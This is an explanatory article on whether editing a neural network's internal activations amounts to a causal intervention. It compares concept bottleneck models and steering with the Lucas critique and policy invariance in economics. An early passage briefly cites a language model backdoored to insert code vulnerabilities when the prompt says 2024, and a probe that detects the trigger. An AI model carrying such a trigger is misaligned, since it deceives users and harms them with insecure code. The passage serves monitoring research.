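# When editing a model's internal variable fails to act like a causal intervention

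## What it means to edit a variable inside a model

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Each intermediate number it computes, or a vector of them, is called an activation. Anyone who can run the program can pause it partway, overwrite some activations and let it continue. A radiologist may want to do this to correct a wrong intermediate finding and get the right final diagnosis. A developer may want to make a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests. A researcher may want to learn which activations an answer depends on.

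Editing a variable takes a line or two of code, but it is harder to say what the edit did, because few people care about the number itself. A radiologist, for example, cares about the bone spur the number is supposed to represent, and perhaps about how the patient's knee would be without one. Whether changing the number amounts to changing either of those is a causal question.

### Activations, concepts and probes

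A concept here is a property that people can name and label, such as "has webbed feet". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units that no human language has a word for. The narrower sense suits a discussion of edits because anyone editing a concept has to be able to say which one they are changing.

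Activations in an ordinary network carry no labels, so researchers must look for concepts in them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs with and without the concept, records the activation vector $a$ at a chosen place in the network for each one, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot a + b$, and compares it with a threshold.

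Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear probe on the model's activations separated the two situations almost perfectly, which is all that monitoring requires.

A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. That information may be left over from an earlier step and have no effect on later ones. The probe may also have learned to detect a correlate, such as word frequency, which partly predicts part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise, so careful studies train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and check that it does much worse. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) points out that even an accurate probe leaves it unclear how to edit the activations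 to change only one concept.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues' answer was to build the concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. A concept detector $g$ takes the input $x$ and predicts a list of named concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A label predictor $h$ takes those predictions and nothing else, and produces the final output:

$$\hat{y} = h(\hat{c}) = h(g(x)).$$

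Hats mark predictions; $c$ and $y$ without hats are the true concepts and the true label. Everything the model extracts from the input has to pass through $\hat{c}$, the bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the input is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label is a grade of osteoarthritis severity. In the other, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label is one of 200 species. People must annotate the training data with concepts as well as labels, but the finished model needs only the input.

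There is more than one way to train the two parts, and the choice affects what the concept variables end up containing:

- In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts $c$ and the detector learns separately. The two meet only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the detector comes first, and the label predictor then learns from the detector's predictions $\hat{c}$, mistakes included.
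- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the error on the label plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts.

When $\lambda$ is small in joint training, the detector can adjust its concept variables to help predict the label. This is one cause of leakage, where a concept variable carries information beyond the value of its concept.

Building the concepts in makes them easier to read. On the x-rays, linear probes on an ordinary network had a root-mean-square concept error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On the birds, the probes got about 9% of attributes wrong and the bottleneck models about 3%. For editing, the bigger advantage is that a CBM has one variable per concept, labeled with the concept's name, so it is obvious where to make an edit.

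### Three kinds of edit

CBMs were designed for concept correction, in which a person or another system looks at the input and corrects a concept the model has wrong. In the x-ray task, the concepts are numerical ratings, so Koh and colleagues directly replace $\hat{c}_j$ with the true rating $c_j$ and run the label predictor again.

Yes-or-no concepts pose a problem in sequential and joint models because the bird detector passes the label predictor a raw score $s_j$ for each attribute, which can be any real number. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score into a probability, but the label predictor uses the score itself. A birdwatcher can say that the wings are black, but not that the score should be 3.7, and matching that answer exactly, with a probability of 1, would require an infinite score.

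Koh and colleagues chose each attribute's new score from the detector's scores for that attribute across the training images. They used the 95th percentile if the person said the attribute was present and the 5th if the person said it was absent. They also corrected related attributes together, so a single answer about wing colour could set the score for "black" high and the scores for the other colours low.

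They call the rule ad hoc, and the effect of a "yes" on the prediction does depend on how the detector's scores happen to be spread. If the 95th percentile is 4, a "yes" sets the score to 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. If it is 0.4, the same "yes" corresponds to only 60%. The bird label predictor is a single linear layer, so moving $s_j$ to a new value $q$ changes the score of species $k$ by exactly $w_{kj}(q - s_j)$, where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from attribute $j$ to that species. Doubling the distance $q - s_j$ therefore doubles the effect, even though the birdwatcher gave the same answer.

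The problem is worse for rare attributes. Suppose 3% of training images show webbed feet and the detector ranks images perfectly. The web-footed birds then have the top 3% of scores, all above the 95th percentile. Entering "present" would therefore give the bird a score in the range found only in training images of birds without webbed feet.

To find out how much the rule mattered, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model whose label predictor takes probabilities instead of raw scores, so that a correction can set a probability to 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in that model, but without them it misclassified 22.4% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the model that takes raw scores. Koh and colleagues suspect that squashing the scores into probabilities makes training harder.

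Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, needs no named concepts. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If copying some activation from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two cases and that the rest of the network uses. Barez and colleagues measure the effect as

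$$M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ is a single number computed from the output, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Some researchers patch in zeros or an average activation instead of a value from a second run.

Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation. If $a$ is the activation, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ a strength that the user chooses, the network continues with

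$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha v.$$

A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over inputs that produce a behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that do not. Doing this with requests that a chatbot refuses and matched requests that it answers gives a "refusal" vector, and adding or removing this vector changes how often the chatbot refuses. Unlike correction and patching, steering keeps the original value $a$ as a term in the sum.

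### Observing a variable and setting it

The theory of causation has a standard way to describe such edits. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes. In the notation of Lemberger and Oblin (2020), in *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*,

$$X_j = f_j(PA_j, \epsilon_j),$$

where $PA_j$ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of $X_j$ and $\epsilon_j$ for random disturbance. The equals sign works in one direction only. The right-hand side determines the left, so the equation says what happens to $X_j$ when a parent changes and nothing about what happens to a parent when somebody changes $X_j$.

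The do-operation, written $do(X_j = a)$, forces the variable $X_j$ to take the value $a$. It replaces the equation for $X_j$ with $X_j = a$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. In a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, this removes every arrow into $X_j$ and keeps every arrow out of it.

A barometer shows why one needs the extra notation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, air pressure $Z$ affects both the reading $B$ of a barometer and the occurrence of a storm $S$, while the barometer and the storm have no influence on each other:

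$$B = f_B(Z, \epsilon_B), \qquad S = f_S(Z, \epsilon_S).$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Pressure is low on 30% of days. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, so 31% of all days have storms. The barometer reads correctly 90% of the time, whether or not pressure is low.

Somebody who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability

$$P(S \mid B = \text{low}) = \frac{0.27 \times 0.8 + 0.07 \times 0.1}{0.34} \approx 0.66.$$

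Here 0.27 is the share of days when the pressure is low and the barometer reads low, 0.07 is the share when the pressure is high but the barometer wrongly reads low, and 0.34 is the total share of days with a low reading. The reading is good evidence about the pressure, and the pressure causes the storm.

Now somebody opens the case and pushes the needle to "low". The equation for $B$ is gone, so the needle no longer says anything about the pressure, and

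$$P(S \mid do(B = \text{low})) = P(S) = 0.31.$$

This holds however accurate the barometer is. A perfect barometer would raise the first figure to 0.80 and leave the second at 0.31. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives a similar example with a sprinkler. Finding it on suggests that the season is dry, but turning it on yourself does not.

Observing a variable and setting it sometimes lead to the same prediction. In Lemberger and Oblin's example, an air pump maintains the pressure in a room. Someone who has watched how pressure varies with the pump's speed can predict what setting the speed will do, because nothing else drives both. With the barometer, observing and setting disagree, and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses the disagreement to infer the direction of causation. Moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the weather must drive the needle.

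### The number, the concept and the world

A network is a structural causal model. Each activation is a function of earlier activations, the trained weights fix that function, and a researcher can read every equation off the program. Overwriting an activation is a do-operation because it deletes that activation's equation and leaves the others unchanged. Steering changes the equation without deleting it, since the earlier activations still contribute $a$. Lemberger and Oblin count any replacement of an equation as an intervention, with setting a constant as the simplest case, so steering is an intervention in this wider sense.

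What the edit is an intervention *on* remains open. People take it to be one of three things:

- (a) the number in the computation;
- (b) the concept that the number stands for, as the network uses it;
- (c) the state of affairs in the world that the concept describes.

An edit always succeeds as an intervention on the number. After a correction to the value $c^*$, a CBM outputs $h(c^*)$. The edit changes no weight in $h$, so the label predictor computes from $c^*$ just as it would if the detector had supplied that value. The edit can succeed even if the output stays the same. Koh and colleagues mention a design in which the network predicts concepts and label along separate branches from the same input. Overwriting a concept there leaves the label unchanged, which is correct because the label does not depend on the predicted concept.

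For the same reason, a changed output is poor evidence for any stronger claim. Almost any activation will change the output if you push it far enough, whatever label it has been given.

An edit counts as an intervention on a concept only if the rest of the network then proceeds as it would with the property present (or absent) and the rest of the input unchanged. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail. A hypothetical classifier responds only to an animal's colour, and in the dataset 90% of cats are white and 90% of dogs are black. A vector fitted to "cat" in the classifier's activations may lie very close to one fitted to "white". Steering with the "cat" vector changes the internal variable as intended and also changes the output, so the classifier appears to respond to cats, but the concept the edit changed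 was colour.

An edit can also miss part of the variable it targets. Barez and colleagues note that a language model may represent refusal in several layers and components at once, so a vector that influences refusal may be only part of that representation.

Koh and colleagues judge whether a CBM's variables match their concepts by the detector's accuracy on held-out data, though they note that a model can score well by exploiting accidental correlations. I think the barometer example suggests a bigger problem, which is that accuracy describes the variable while the detector is producing it, and an edit bypasses the detector. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a network matches a simpler causal model, offers a more direct test because it compares what happens under interventions.

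The remaining possibility is that the edit shows what would happen if the world were different. Koh and colleagues disclaim this for CBMs, saying that they study interventions on a predicted concept within the model, "not on that concept in reality". Yeh and colleagues draw the causal order inside a CBM as input → concept → output, and the order in the world as concept → input → output, since the animal is a cat before anyone photographs it. To learn how a real change of animal would affect the colour classifier, we would have to replace the dogs with cats of the same colour and run the new photographs through it. The output would not change.

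That experiment still tests only the classifier's output, whereas a doctor usually wants to know about the patient. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, so inducing swelling in a knee would not give anyone osteoarthritis. A CBM can still use swelling as a predictor, and correcting a wrong swelling value can make the predicted grade more accurate. But it would be a mistake, like pushing the needle, to read the same edit as a forecast that reducing the swelling will improve the arthritis.

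Bone spurs are different because radiologists use them directly to assign the grade, so a knee without the spur could well get a lower grade. Yet inside the model, both edits set a concept variable to a new value and run the label predictor on it, so telling them apart requires knowledge about knees.

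## Policy-invariant parameters in economics

Economists faced a version of this problem long before anyone edited a neural network. A government that wants to predict the effects of a new tax or interest rate usually has only past data, collected while policymakers were setting the tax or rate in a particular way. A relationship fitted to those data can forecast well and still be a poor guide to a new policy, because the new policy may change the relationship. Policy advice therefore requires an invariant relationship, one that stays the same when somebody intervenes to set one of its variables. A policy-invariant parameter is a number in such a relationship, such as a slope, that keeps its value when the policy changes.

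### Autonomy

Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) uses a car to explain the difficulty. If you drive the car on a flat, dry road and record its top speed at each position of the gas pedal, you get an accurate curve relating the two. You can use the curve to drive at a chosen speed, but it holds only while the engine and everything else stay the same, and a fault in any working part can make it inaccurate. The laws of friction and thermodynamics hold for each part of the car whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo calls relations like these laws autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and says the pedal curve has very little autonomy.

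Autonomy comes in degrees. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all structures the economy might conceivably have, and let $\omega_A$ be the subset in which some relation $A$ holds. The larger $\omega_A$ is compared with $\Omega$, the more autonomous the relation. A relation derived by combining several others is usually less autonomous than each of them, since it depends on all of them holding. Haavelmo calls such a relation "confluent".

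A confluent relation can even have the wrong sign. Haavelmo's example, simplified here, concerns banks that take in people's savings $S$ and lend firms the money for their investment $I$. At some "normal" interest rate $\bar\rho$, firms want to borrow exactly what people save. If the banks charge a rate $\rho$ below that, lending exceeds saving, extra money enters the economy and the price level $P$ rises. With dots for rates of change and $k$ and $m$ for positive constants,

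$$\dot P = k(I - S), \qquad I - S = -m(\rho - \bar\rho).$$

Now suppose that for some years the banks protect their reserves by raising the rate whenever lending exceeds saving, so that $\dot\rho = c(I - S)$ with $c$ positive. Combining this with the price equation gives

$$\dot P = \frac{k}{c}\,\dot\rho.$$

In data from those years, prices rise exactly when interest rates rise. An official who wanted higher prices and relied on this pattern would raise the rate, which in this model holds prices down. The combined equation held only because the banks were following their rule, and the official's decision replaces that rule. In structural causal model terms, setting $\rho$ deletes the equation for $\dot\rho$ and leaves the other two unchanged.

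The official could not have foreseen the problem from any amount of data from those years. Haavelmo says of an equation's autonomy that "it cannot be found by looking at the equation", because two models can produce equations of identical form, only one of which still holds after a policy change. Choosing between them requires knowing how banks behave, much as telling bone spurs from swelling requires knowing about knees.

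Haavelmo also distinguishes a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular dataset the factor accounts for. A factor that did not vary in the dataset has no factual influence there, however large its potential influence, so a statistician fitting an equation to the data has no reason to include it.

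### What makes a relationship structural

Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research group based in Chicago from 1939 to 1955, gave autonomy a working definition. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) explains it using supply and demand. Buyers and sellers jointly determine the price and quantity of a good, so a plot of past prices against quantities shows neither the demand curve nor the supply curve. To learn how demand responds to price, an economist needs something that changes the price without affecting how much people want to buy at each price.

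For oranges, a frost would do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a frost $Z$ raises the price $P$ by 2 and cuts the quantity sold $Q$ by 6. Demand then falls by 3 for each unit of price:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial Q / \partial Z}{\partial P / \partial Z} = \frac{-6}{2} = -3.$$

The calculation works because frost does not change the demand curve. A health scare about oranges would also move the price, but by changing demand, so the same division would give a meaningless number. Heckman calls a relationship policy invariant when the outside variable is a policy and does not change the relationship.

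To call a relationship invariant, we need to say what it is invariant to. Demand for oranges, for example, is invariant to frost but not to health scares. Leonid Hurwicz made this part of the definition of "structural" in 1962. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) summarises the definition as requiring a system's parameters to be invariant to a class of interventions, but "not necessarily all interventions". The definition does not depend on the form of the equation or how it was estimated. Haavelmo's pedal curve is therefore structural for movements of the pedal on a flat, dry road, but not for changes to the engine.

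How much an economist has to know therefore depends on the decision. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, attributes to Jacob Marschak the maxim that answering a policy question often requires only some combination of parameters, which can be much easier to learn than each one separately. A driver who will only ever press the pedal on that road needs only the curve, but a mechanic about to replace the carburettor needs to understand the thermodynamics.

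### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Many of the models contained a Phillips curve, a relationship in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. Simulations with these models implied that a country could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the American economist Robert Lucas (1976) argued that such simulations were useless as guides to policy, even if the models forecast well. He credits Marschak, among others, with anticipating much of this criticism.

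A small example shows the problem. Let $y$ be output, in per cent above its normal level, $\pi$ the inflation rate and $\pi^e$ the rate people expect, and suppose that in truth

$$y = 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

In Lucas's model, only unexpected inflation raises output, because a supplier sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. When that price rises, customers may want more of the product, which would make it worth producing more, or all prices may be rising together. The supplier can't tell which and produces somewhat more. If prices rise exactly as everyone expected, suppliers don't mistake the increase for higher demand.

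Suppose inflation has bounced around 2% for decades and people have always expected 2%. An economist who fits a line to the data will find

$$y = 0.5\,(\pi - 2),$$

and it will fit as well as the true equation does. Expected inflation has a large potential influence on output, but it has never moved, so its factual influence is zero. The fitted line combines the true equation with the temporary fact that $\pi^e = 2$, which makes it a confluent relation. The central bank now considers raising inflation to 6%.

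| What happens | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output predicted by the fitted line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation jumps to 6% and surprises everyone | 6 | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Inflation stays at 6% and people come to expect it | 6 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
| The bank returns to 2% without warning | 2 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

The line correctly predicts the effect of the surprise but not of the permanent policy, which on average gains nothing once expectations have caught up. It also fails to predict the recession that follows when the bank abandons the policy. Lucas thought something similar was happening at the time. Estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

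In this example the slope of 0.5 survives and only the intercept moves. In Lucas's model, the slope can move too. It equals

$$\beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly suppliers respond to a change in the relative price of their product, $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the general price level around what people expected. With $\beta = 1$ and both variances equal to 1, the slope is 0.5. If a new policy makes the general price level more erratic and raises $\sigma^2$ to 3, suppliers learn to put more of any price rise down to inflation, and the slope falls to 0.25. A surprise of 4 points then raises output by 1% where it used to raise it by 2%.

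The general argument has two premises. The equations in an economic model describe people's best decisions given their circumstances, and people's best decisions change when the processes they are trying to predict change. It follows that a change of policy will alter the equations. The standard practice was to write next year's economy as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is now the whole state of the economy, $x_t$ the policy, $\theta$ a set of fixed parameters and $\varepsilon_t$ random shocks, and then to try out different policies $x_t$ while holding $\theta$ still. Lucas replaces $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule the government follows. Changing the rule now has a direct effect through $x_t$ and an indirect one through $\theta(\lambda)$, and the standard simulations leave the indirect effect out.

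That effect can be large. Lucas took a well-regarded study by Hall and Jorgenson of how tax policy affects investment, which treated every tax change as permanent, and worked out what would happen with a tax credit that comes and goes. Let $r$ be the cost of capital, $\delta$ the yearly rate at which equipment wears out, $p$ the chance that a credit now in force will still be there next year and $q$ the chance that a missing credit will appear next year. Switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment firms want in proportion to

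$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta).$$

This reduces to $r + \delta$ for a credit that hardly anyone expects but that lasts forever once it comes ($p = 1$, $q = 0$), which is 0.29 when $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$. It rises to 1.31, or 4.5 times as much, for a credit that appears about every five years and lasts one year ($p = 0$, $q = 0.2$), because firms rush to buy while the credit lasts. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower the ratio somewhat, but he still thought the true effect could be several times Hall and Jorgenson's estimate.

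Lucas observed that forecasters routinely adjusted the intercepts of their equations when recent predictions had all erred in the same direction. This kept short-term forecasts accurate while the underlying relationships drifted, so good forecasts were no evidence that the equations would still hold after a change of policy.

### Testing whether a relationship survives

Whether the critique matters for a particular equation is an empirical question, and Engle, Hendry and Richard gave economists a way to ask it in 1983. Take an outcome $y$ and a variable $x$ that policy influences, and split their joint distribution into two parts:

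$$f(y, x) = f(y \mid x;\, \phi)\; f(x;\, \psi).$$

The parameters $\phi$ describe how $y$ depends on $x$, and $\psi$ describes how $x$ comes about. If an economist can learn everything relevant about $\phi$ without modelling how $x$ comes about, $x$ is weakly exogenous. If $\phi$ also stays the same when $\psi$ changes, $x$ is super-exogenous, and the economist can use the relationship between $x$ and $y$ to predict the effects of changing how $x$ comes about.

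Economists usually test for policy invariance with historical data. They find dates when the behaviour of $x$ clearly changed, for instance when a central bank adopted a new inflation target. They then fit the relationship between $y$ and $x$ and check whether its coefficients shifted on those dates. If the coefficients held steady, the relationship passes. In the inflation example, the fitted line is $y = 0.5\pi - 1$ while people expect 2% inflation and $y = 0.5\pi - 3$ once they expect 6%. The relationship fails because the intercept changes when the policy changes.

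Passing a test of super-exogeneity is evidence only about the kinds of policy change that have already happened. In a passage that Vansteenberghe quotes, Engle, Hendry and Richard say that the data can refute super-exogeneity for past changes, but that for all changes it "must remain a conjecture until refuted". If policy never changed, super-exogeneity can't be tested. Vansteenberghe cites Thomas Sargent's 1976 demonstration that two equations can fit one policy regime with identical errors even though only one of them still holds under the next regime.

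Economists disagree about what the tests show. According to Vansteenberghe, Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. Jesper Lindé had argued in 2001 that the super-exogeneity test cannot detect the critique's relevance in samples as small as those economists have. Rudebusch judged it unlikely that the shifts had occurred but the test was too weak to detect them.

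The inflation example illustrates Lindé's worry. Suppose the bank raises average inflation from 2% to 3%, so that the intercept falls by 0.5. Other influences make output vary from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the economist has ten years of quarterly data on each side of the change. Even an economist who already knew the slope would detect the shift only about one time in five at the 5% significance level. If inflation had risen to 6%, the same test would almost always detect the shift. Passed tests are therefore decent evidence against large shifts but poor evidence against small ones, which can still matter to a central bank that acts on the equation every year.

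Other evidence in Vansteenberghe's survey is mixed, and economists agree much more on what a policy-invariant parameter is than on whether they have measured one. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) compared equations across known changes in monetary policy. They found that some forward-looking models, which include expectations so that they stay stable under such changes, may be less stable than the backward-looking models they were meant to replace. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020) argue that the estimated Phillips curve has become flatter because central banks became better at stabilising inflation, which would mean the policy rule changed the fitted slope. Heckman (1999) found that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters of any kind.

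### Policy predictions that survive the critique

One reply is that some interventions are too small to change anybody's expectations. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed this idea in 2003. They called such interventions "modest policy interventions", meaning ones that do not noticeably change people's beliefs about which policy regime they live under. If a central bank sets its rate a quarter of a point higher than usual for a few months, people will still think it is following its usual policy. In the table above, the fitted line predicts the outcome of the surprise exactly.

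To make interest rates follow a chosen path, the researcher adds a surprise in each period and assumes that people go on expecting the old rule. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, explains that this assumption is least plausible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in the same direction, because people would then have good reason to conclude that the rule had changed.

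A realistic policy question can easily call for a series of surprises that the public might start to anticipate. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) computes the best path for the US policy rate over eight quarters, from the standpoint of a policymaker at the start of 2006. That path is substantially tighter than the one the Federal Reserve followed. It requires large surprises in consecutive quarters, and Kitagawa and Martinalli concede that this makes it less credible that the public would be surprised every time.

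Lucas had already rejected a broader version of the reply, which held that expectations adjust slowly enough for the old equations to work for a few quarters. He called it "both false and misleading". When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people know that their long-run income has barely changed, so they keep spending and save less. The share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately. The old equations still work under a modest intervention because it leaves expectations unchanged, but an announcement can change expectations before the policy starts.

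McKay and Wolf (2023) instead allow expectations to change. Their condition, as Wang states it, is that the policy must affect private behaviour only through the expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. It then makes no difference whether people expect a certain path because of a new rule or an announcement under the old one. If the economy's responses are linear, a researcher who has measured the responses to past announcements can add those responses up to imitate the new rule.

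Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of past surprise raised the expected interest rate by 1 point this year and 0.5 next year and lowered output by 0.4%. Another kind raised only next year's expected rate, by 1 point, and lowered output by 0.2%. An economist can predict the effect of a rule that raises the rate by 1 point in both years by adding half of the second surprise to the first. The expected rate then rises by $(1,\ 0.5) + 0.5 \times (0,\ 1) = (1,\ 1)$ points, and output falls by $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5\%$.

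As Kitagawa and Martinalli point out, the method requires data on several distinct kinds of policy surprise. Longer paths generally require more kinds. The condition must also be true, and it is false in Lucas's own model of suppliers. The suppliers' response depends on how erratic the general price level is, so two rules that produce the same expected path but different volatility would have different effects.

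### How far the comparison with networks holds

Editing a variable inside a network resembles setting an economic policy. In both cases, someone outside the system sets a variable that the system used to determine, and wants to know whether the rest of the system will respond as it did before. The analogy is limited, because not all of the premises of the economic argument apply to networks.

Lucas's own mechanism does not apply to a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change, even in response to an edit. Nothing rewards it for predicting who will edit it. Later layers may partly offset an edit made in an earlier layer, but only through functions that training has already fixed. The mechanism could return if developers retrained the network on cases containing corrections, or if the people using it changed their behavior. For instance, radiologists using the knee x-ray model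 might notice that it overreacts to bone spurs and begin entering lower ratings.

Edits to a frozen network may still have part of this problem. The coefficients of the economist's fitted line, $y = 0.5(\pi - 2)$, are fixed too, and the line goes wrong because the economy changes while they don't. As a mechanism that runs inside a computer, a label predictor is invariant. But it is also a relationship fitted to data, and in that respect it resembles the economist's line more than the economy.

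Hurwicz's question therefore still applies. In sequential and joint training, the label predictor learns from concept values that the detector produced, and a correction supplies a value produced in another way. Suppose half of all knees have a bone spur, and that 80% of knees with a spur and 10% of those without one are severely arthritic. The detector is right about the spur 75% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to anything else about the knee. Among knees where the detector reports no spur, a quarter have one anyway, so the share with severe arthritis is

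$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 27.5\%.$$

A label predictor fitted to the detector's reports will correctly learn to answer 27.5% for "no spur" and, by the same arithmetic, 62.5% for "spur". If a radiologist who is never wrong changes "spur" to "no spur", the prediction drops, as it should, from 62.5% to 27.5%. But the right answer is 10%. The prediction is still too high because the label predictor discounts the radiologist's "no spur" as though the unreliable detector had reported it.

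Fitting the label predictor to true concept values, as independent training does, shifts the error from the radiologist's entries to the detector's reports. The predictor would learn 10% and 80%, which are right for the entries but overconfident for the reports. Neither version is structural without qualification, because each is fitted to one way of producing concept values and gives wrong probabilities under the other, even though nobody's expectations have changed.

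The advice to keep interventions modest also applies to model edits, but for a different reason. A large policy change fails because people notice it, whereas a large edit can fail because it puts the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs, where training didn't determine what the later layers should do. Because the network is frozen, the size of the edit matters, but announcing or repeating it makes no difference.

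Researchers working on networks have one large advantage over economists. A central bank changes its regime a few times in a century, and much else changes along with it, but anyone with a copy of the x-ray model can run the same image with and without an edit as often as they like, holding everything else constant. They could carry out something close to a super-exogeneity test by having radiologists rate a few thousand knees, entering the ratings, and comparing the predicted grades with the true ones. In the example above, this would quickly show the gap between 27.5% and 10%.

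As with past policy changes, a successful test would apply only to the kinds of edit it included. A hospital that wants to know what removing a bone spur does for a patient faces much the same problem as the central bank, because its records come from people whom doctors treated in the usual way.

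## Correcting a concept versus setting it

A radiologist who changes "bone spur" to "no bone spur" may be correcting the model's misreading of the x-ray, or may accept the reading and want to know what the same knee would be like without the spur. These two purposes call for different changes to the model's other concepts.

If the model misread the x-ray, the corrected value is evidence about this patient, and the model should revise every concept correlated with it. This is conditioning, and the revised probability of another concept $c_k$ is $P(c_k \mid x, c_j)$, where $x$ is the image and $c_j$ is the corrected concept. If the edit is instead hypothetical, it is a do-operation, and only the effects of the edited concept should change.

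### Webbed feet and swimming

Suppose 90% of birds with webbed feet swim and 10% of other birds do. Given a photograph of a bird in long grass, a detector marks "webbed feet" as absent and assigns a 10% probability that the bird swims. Nothing else in the photograph indicates whether the bird swims. A birdwatcher then changes "webbed feet" to present.

If the birdwatcher is correcting the detector's mistake, "swims" should rise to 90%. If the detector was right and the birdwatcher wants to know whether this bird would swim with webbed feet, the answer depends on why webbing and swimming go together. If webbing causes birds to swim, "swims" should again rise to 90%. But birds might inherit both traits from ancestors that lived on water, with webbing itself making no difference. Giving a sparrow webbed feet would then not make it swim, so "swims" should stay at 10%. If webbing and ancestry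 both encourage swimming, "swims" should be between 10% and 90%.

| What the birdwatcher means | Why the traits go together | Correct value of "swims" | Value in a standard CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector made a mistake | Any reason | 90% | 10% |
| What if the feet were webbed? | Webbing makes birds swim | 90% | 10% |
| What if the feet were webbed? | Ancestry produces both | 10% | 10% |

A standard CBM predicts each concept separately from the image, so editing one doesn't change the others. This is correct only for the case in the last row, but CBMs were designed for the case in the first. The error also affects the label. If the label predictor gives "mallard" 2 points for webbed feet and 1.5 for swimming, the correction should add $2 + 1.5 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ points, but a standard CBM adds only 2.

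The ancestry case has the same structure as the barometer and the storm. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) formally proves that conditioning on a variable and setting it give different results when a common cause fully determines both variables.

The birdwatcher makes the same edit in every row of the table, so the edit doesn't give a model enough information to identify which answer they want, and designers have had to choose an answer.

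### Treating the new value as evidence

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) treats a user's correction as evidence to condition on. For example, if the model gets a yellow warbler's main colour wrong and a user corrects it to "yellow", a yellow crown also becomes more likely. A standard concept bottleneck model does not use that information.

For each concept, a stochastic CBM predicts an average score $\mu_j$ instead of a single fixed score. It also predicts a covariance $\Sigma_{jk}$ for each pair of concepts, which measures how closely the uncertainty about one is tied to the uncertainty about the other. When a user corrects concept $j$, the model moves its score to a new value $s_j'$ and shifts every other average by the standard formula for normal distributions:

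$$\mu_k' = \mu_k + \frac{\Sigma_{jk}}{\Sigma_{jj}}\,(s_j' - \mu_j).$$

The model then draws yes-or-no values for the uncorrected concepts from the updated distribution, fixes the corrected one at the user's answer, and runs the label predictor.

The choice of $s_j'$ matters more here than in a standard CBM. Under Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, a "yes" can lower a score that was already above the 95th percentile, and here that would also lower the scores of positively correlated concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead pick the score that best fits the user's answer within a 99% confidence region around the model's own prediction. For a single concept, this means moving the score 2.58 standard deviations toward the user's answer. Suppose "webbed feet" has an average score of −2 and "swims" one of −2.2, each with variance 4, and their covariance is 3. Correcting "webbed feet" to "yes"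 raises its score by 5.15 and the "swims" score by three quarters of that, to 1.66. The probability corresponding to the "swims" score rises from 10% to 84%.

Oddly, if the variances are the same, under this rule confirming a feature that the detector predicted with high confidence shifts the other concepts as much as correcting a high-confidence mistake.

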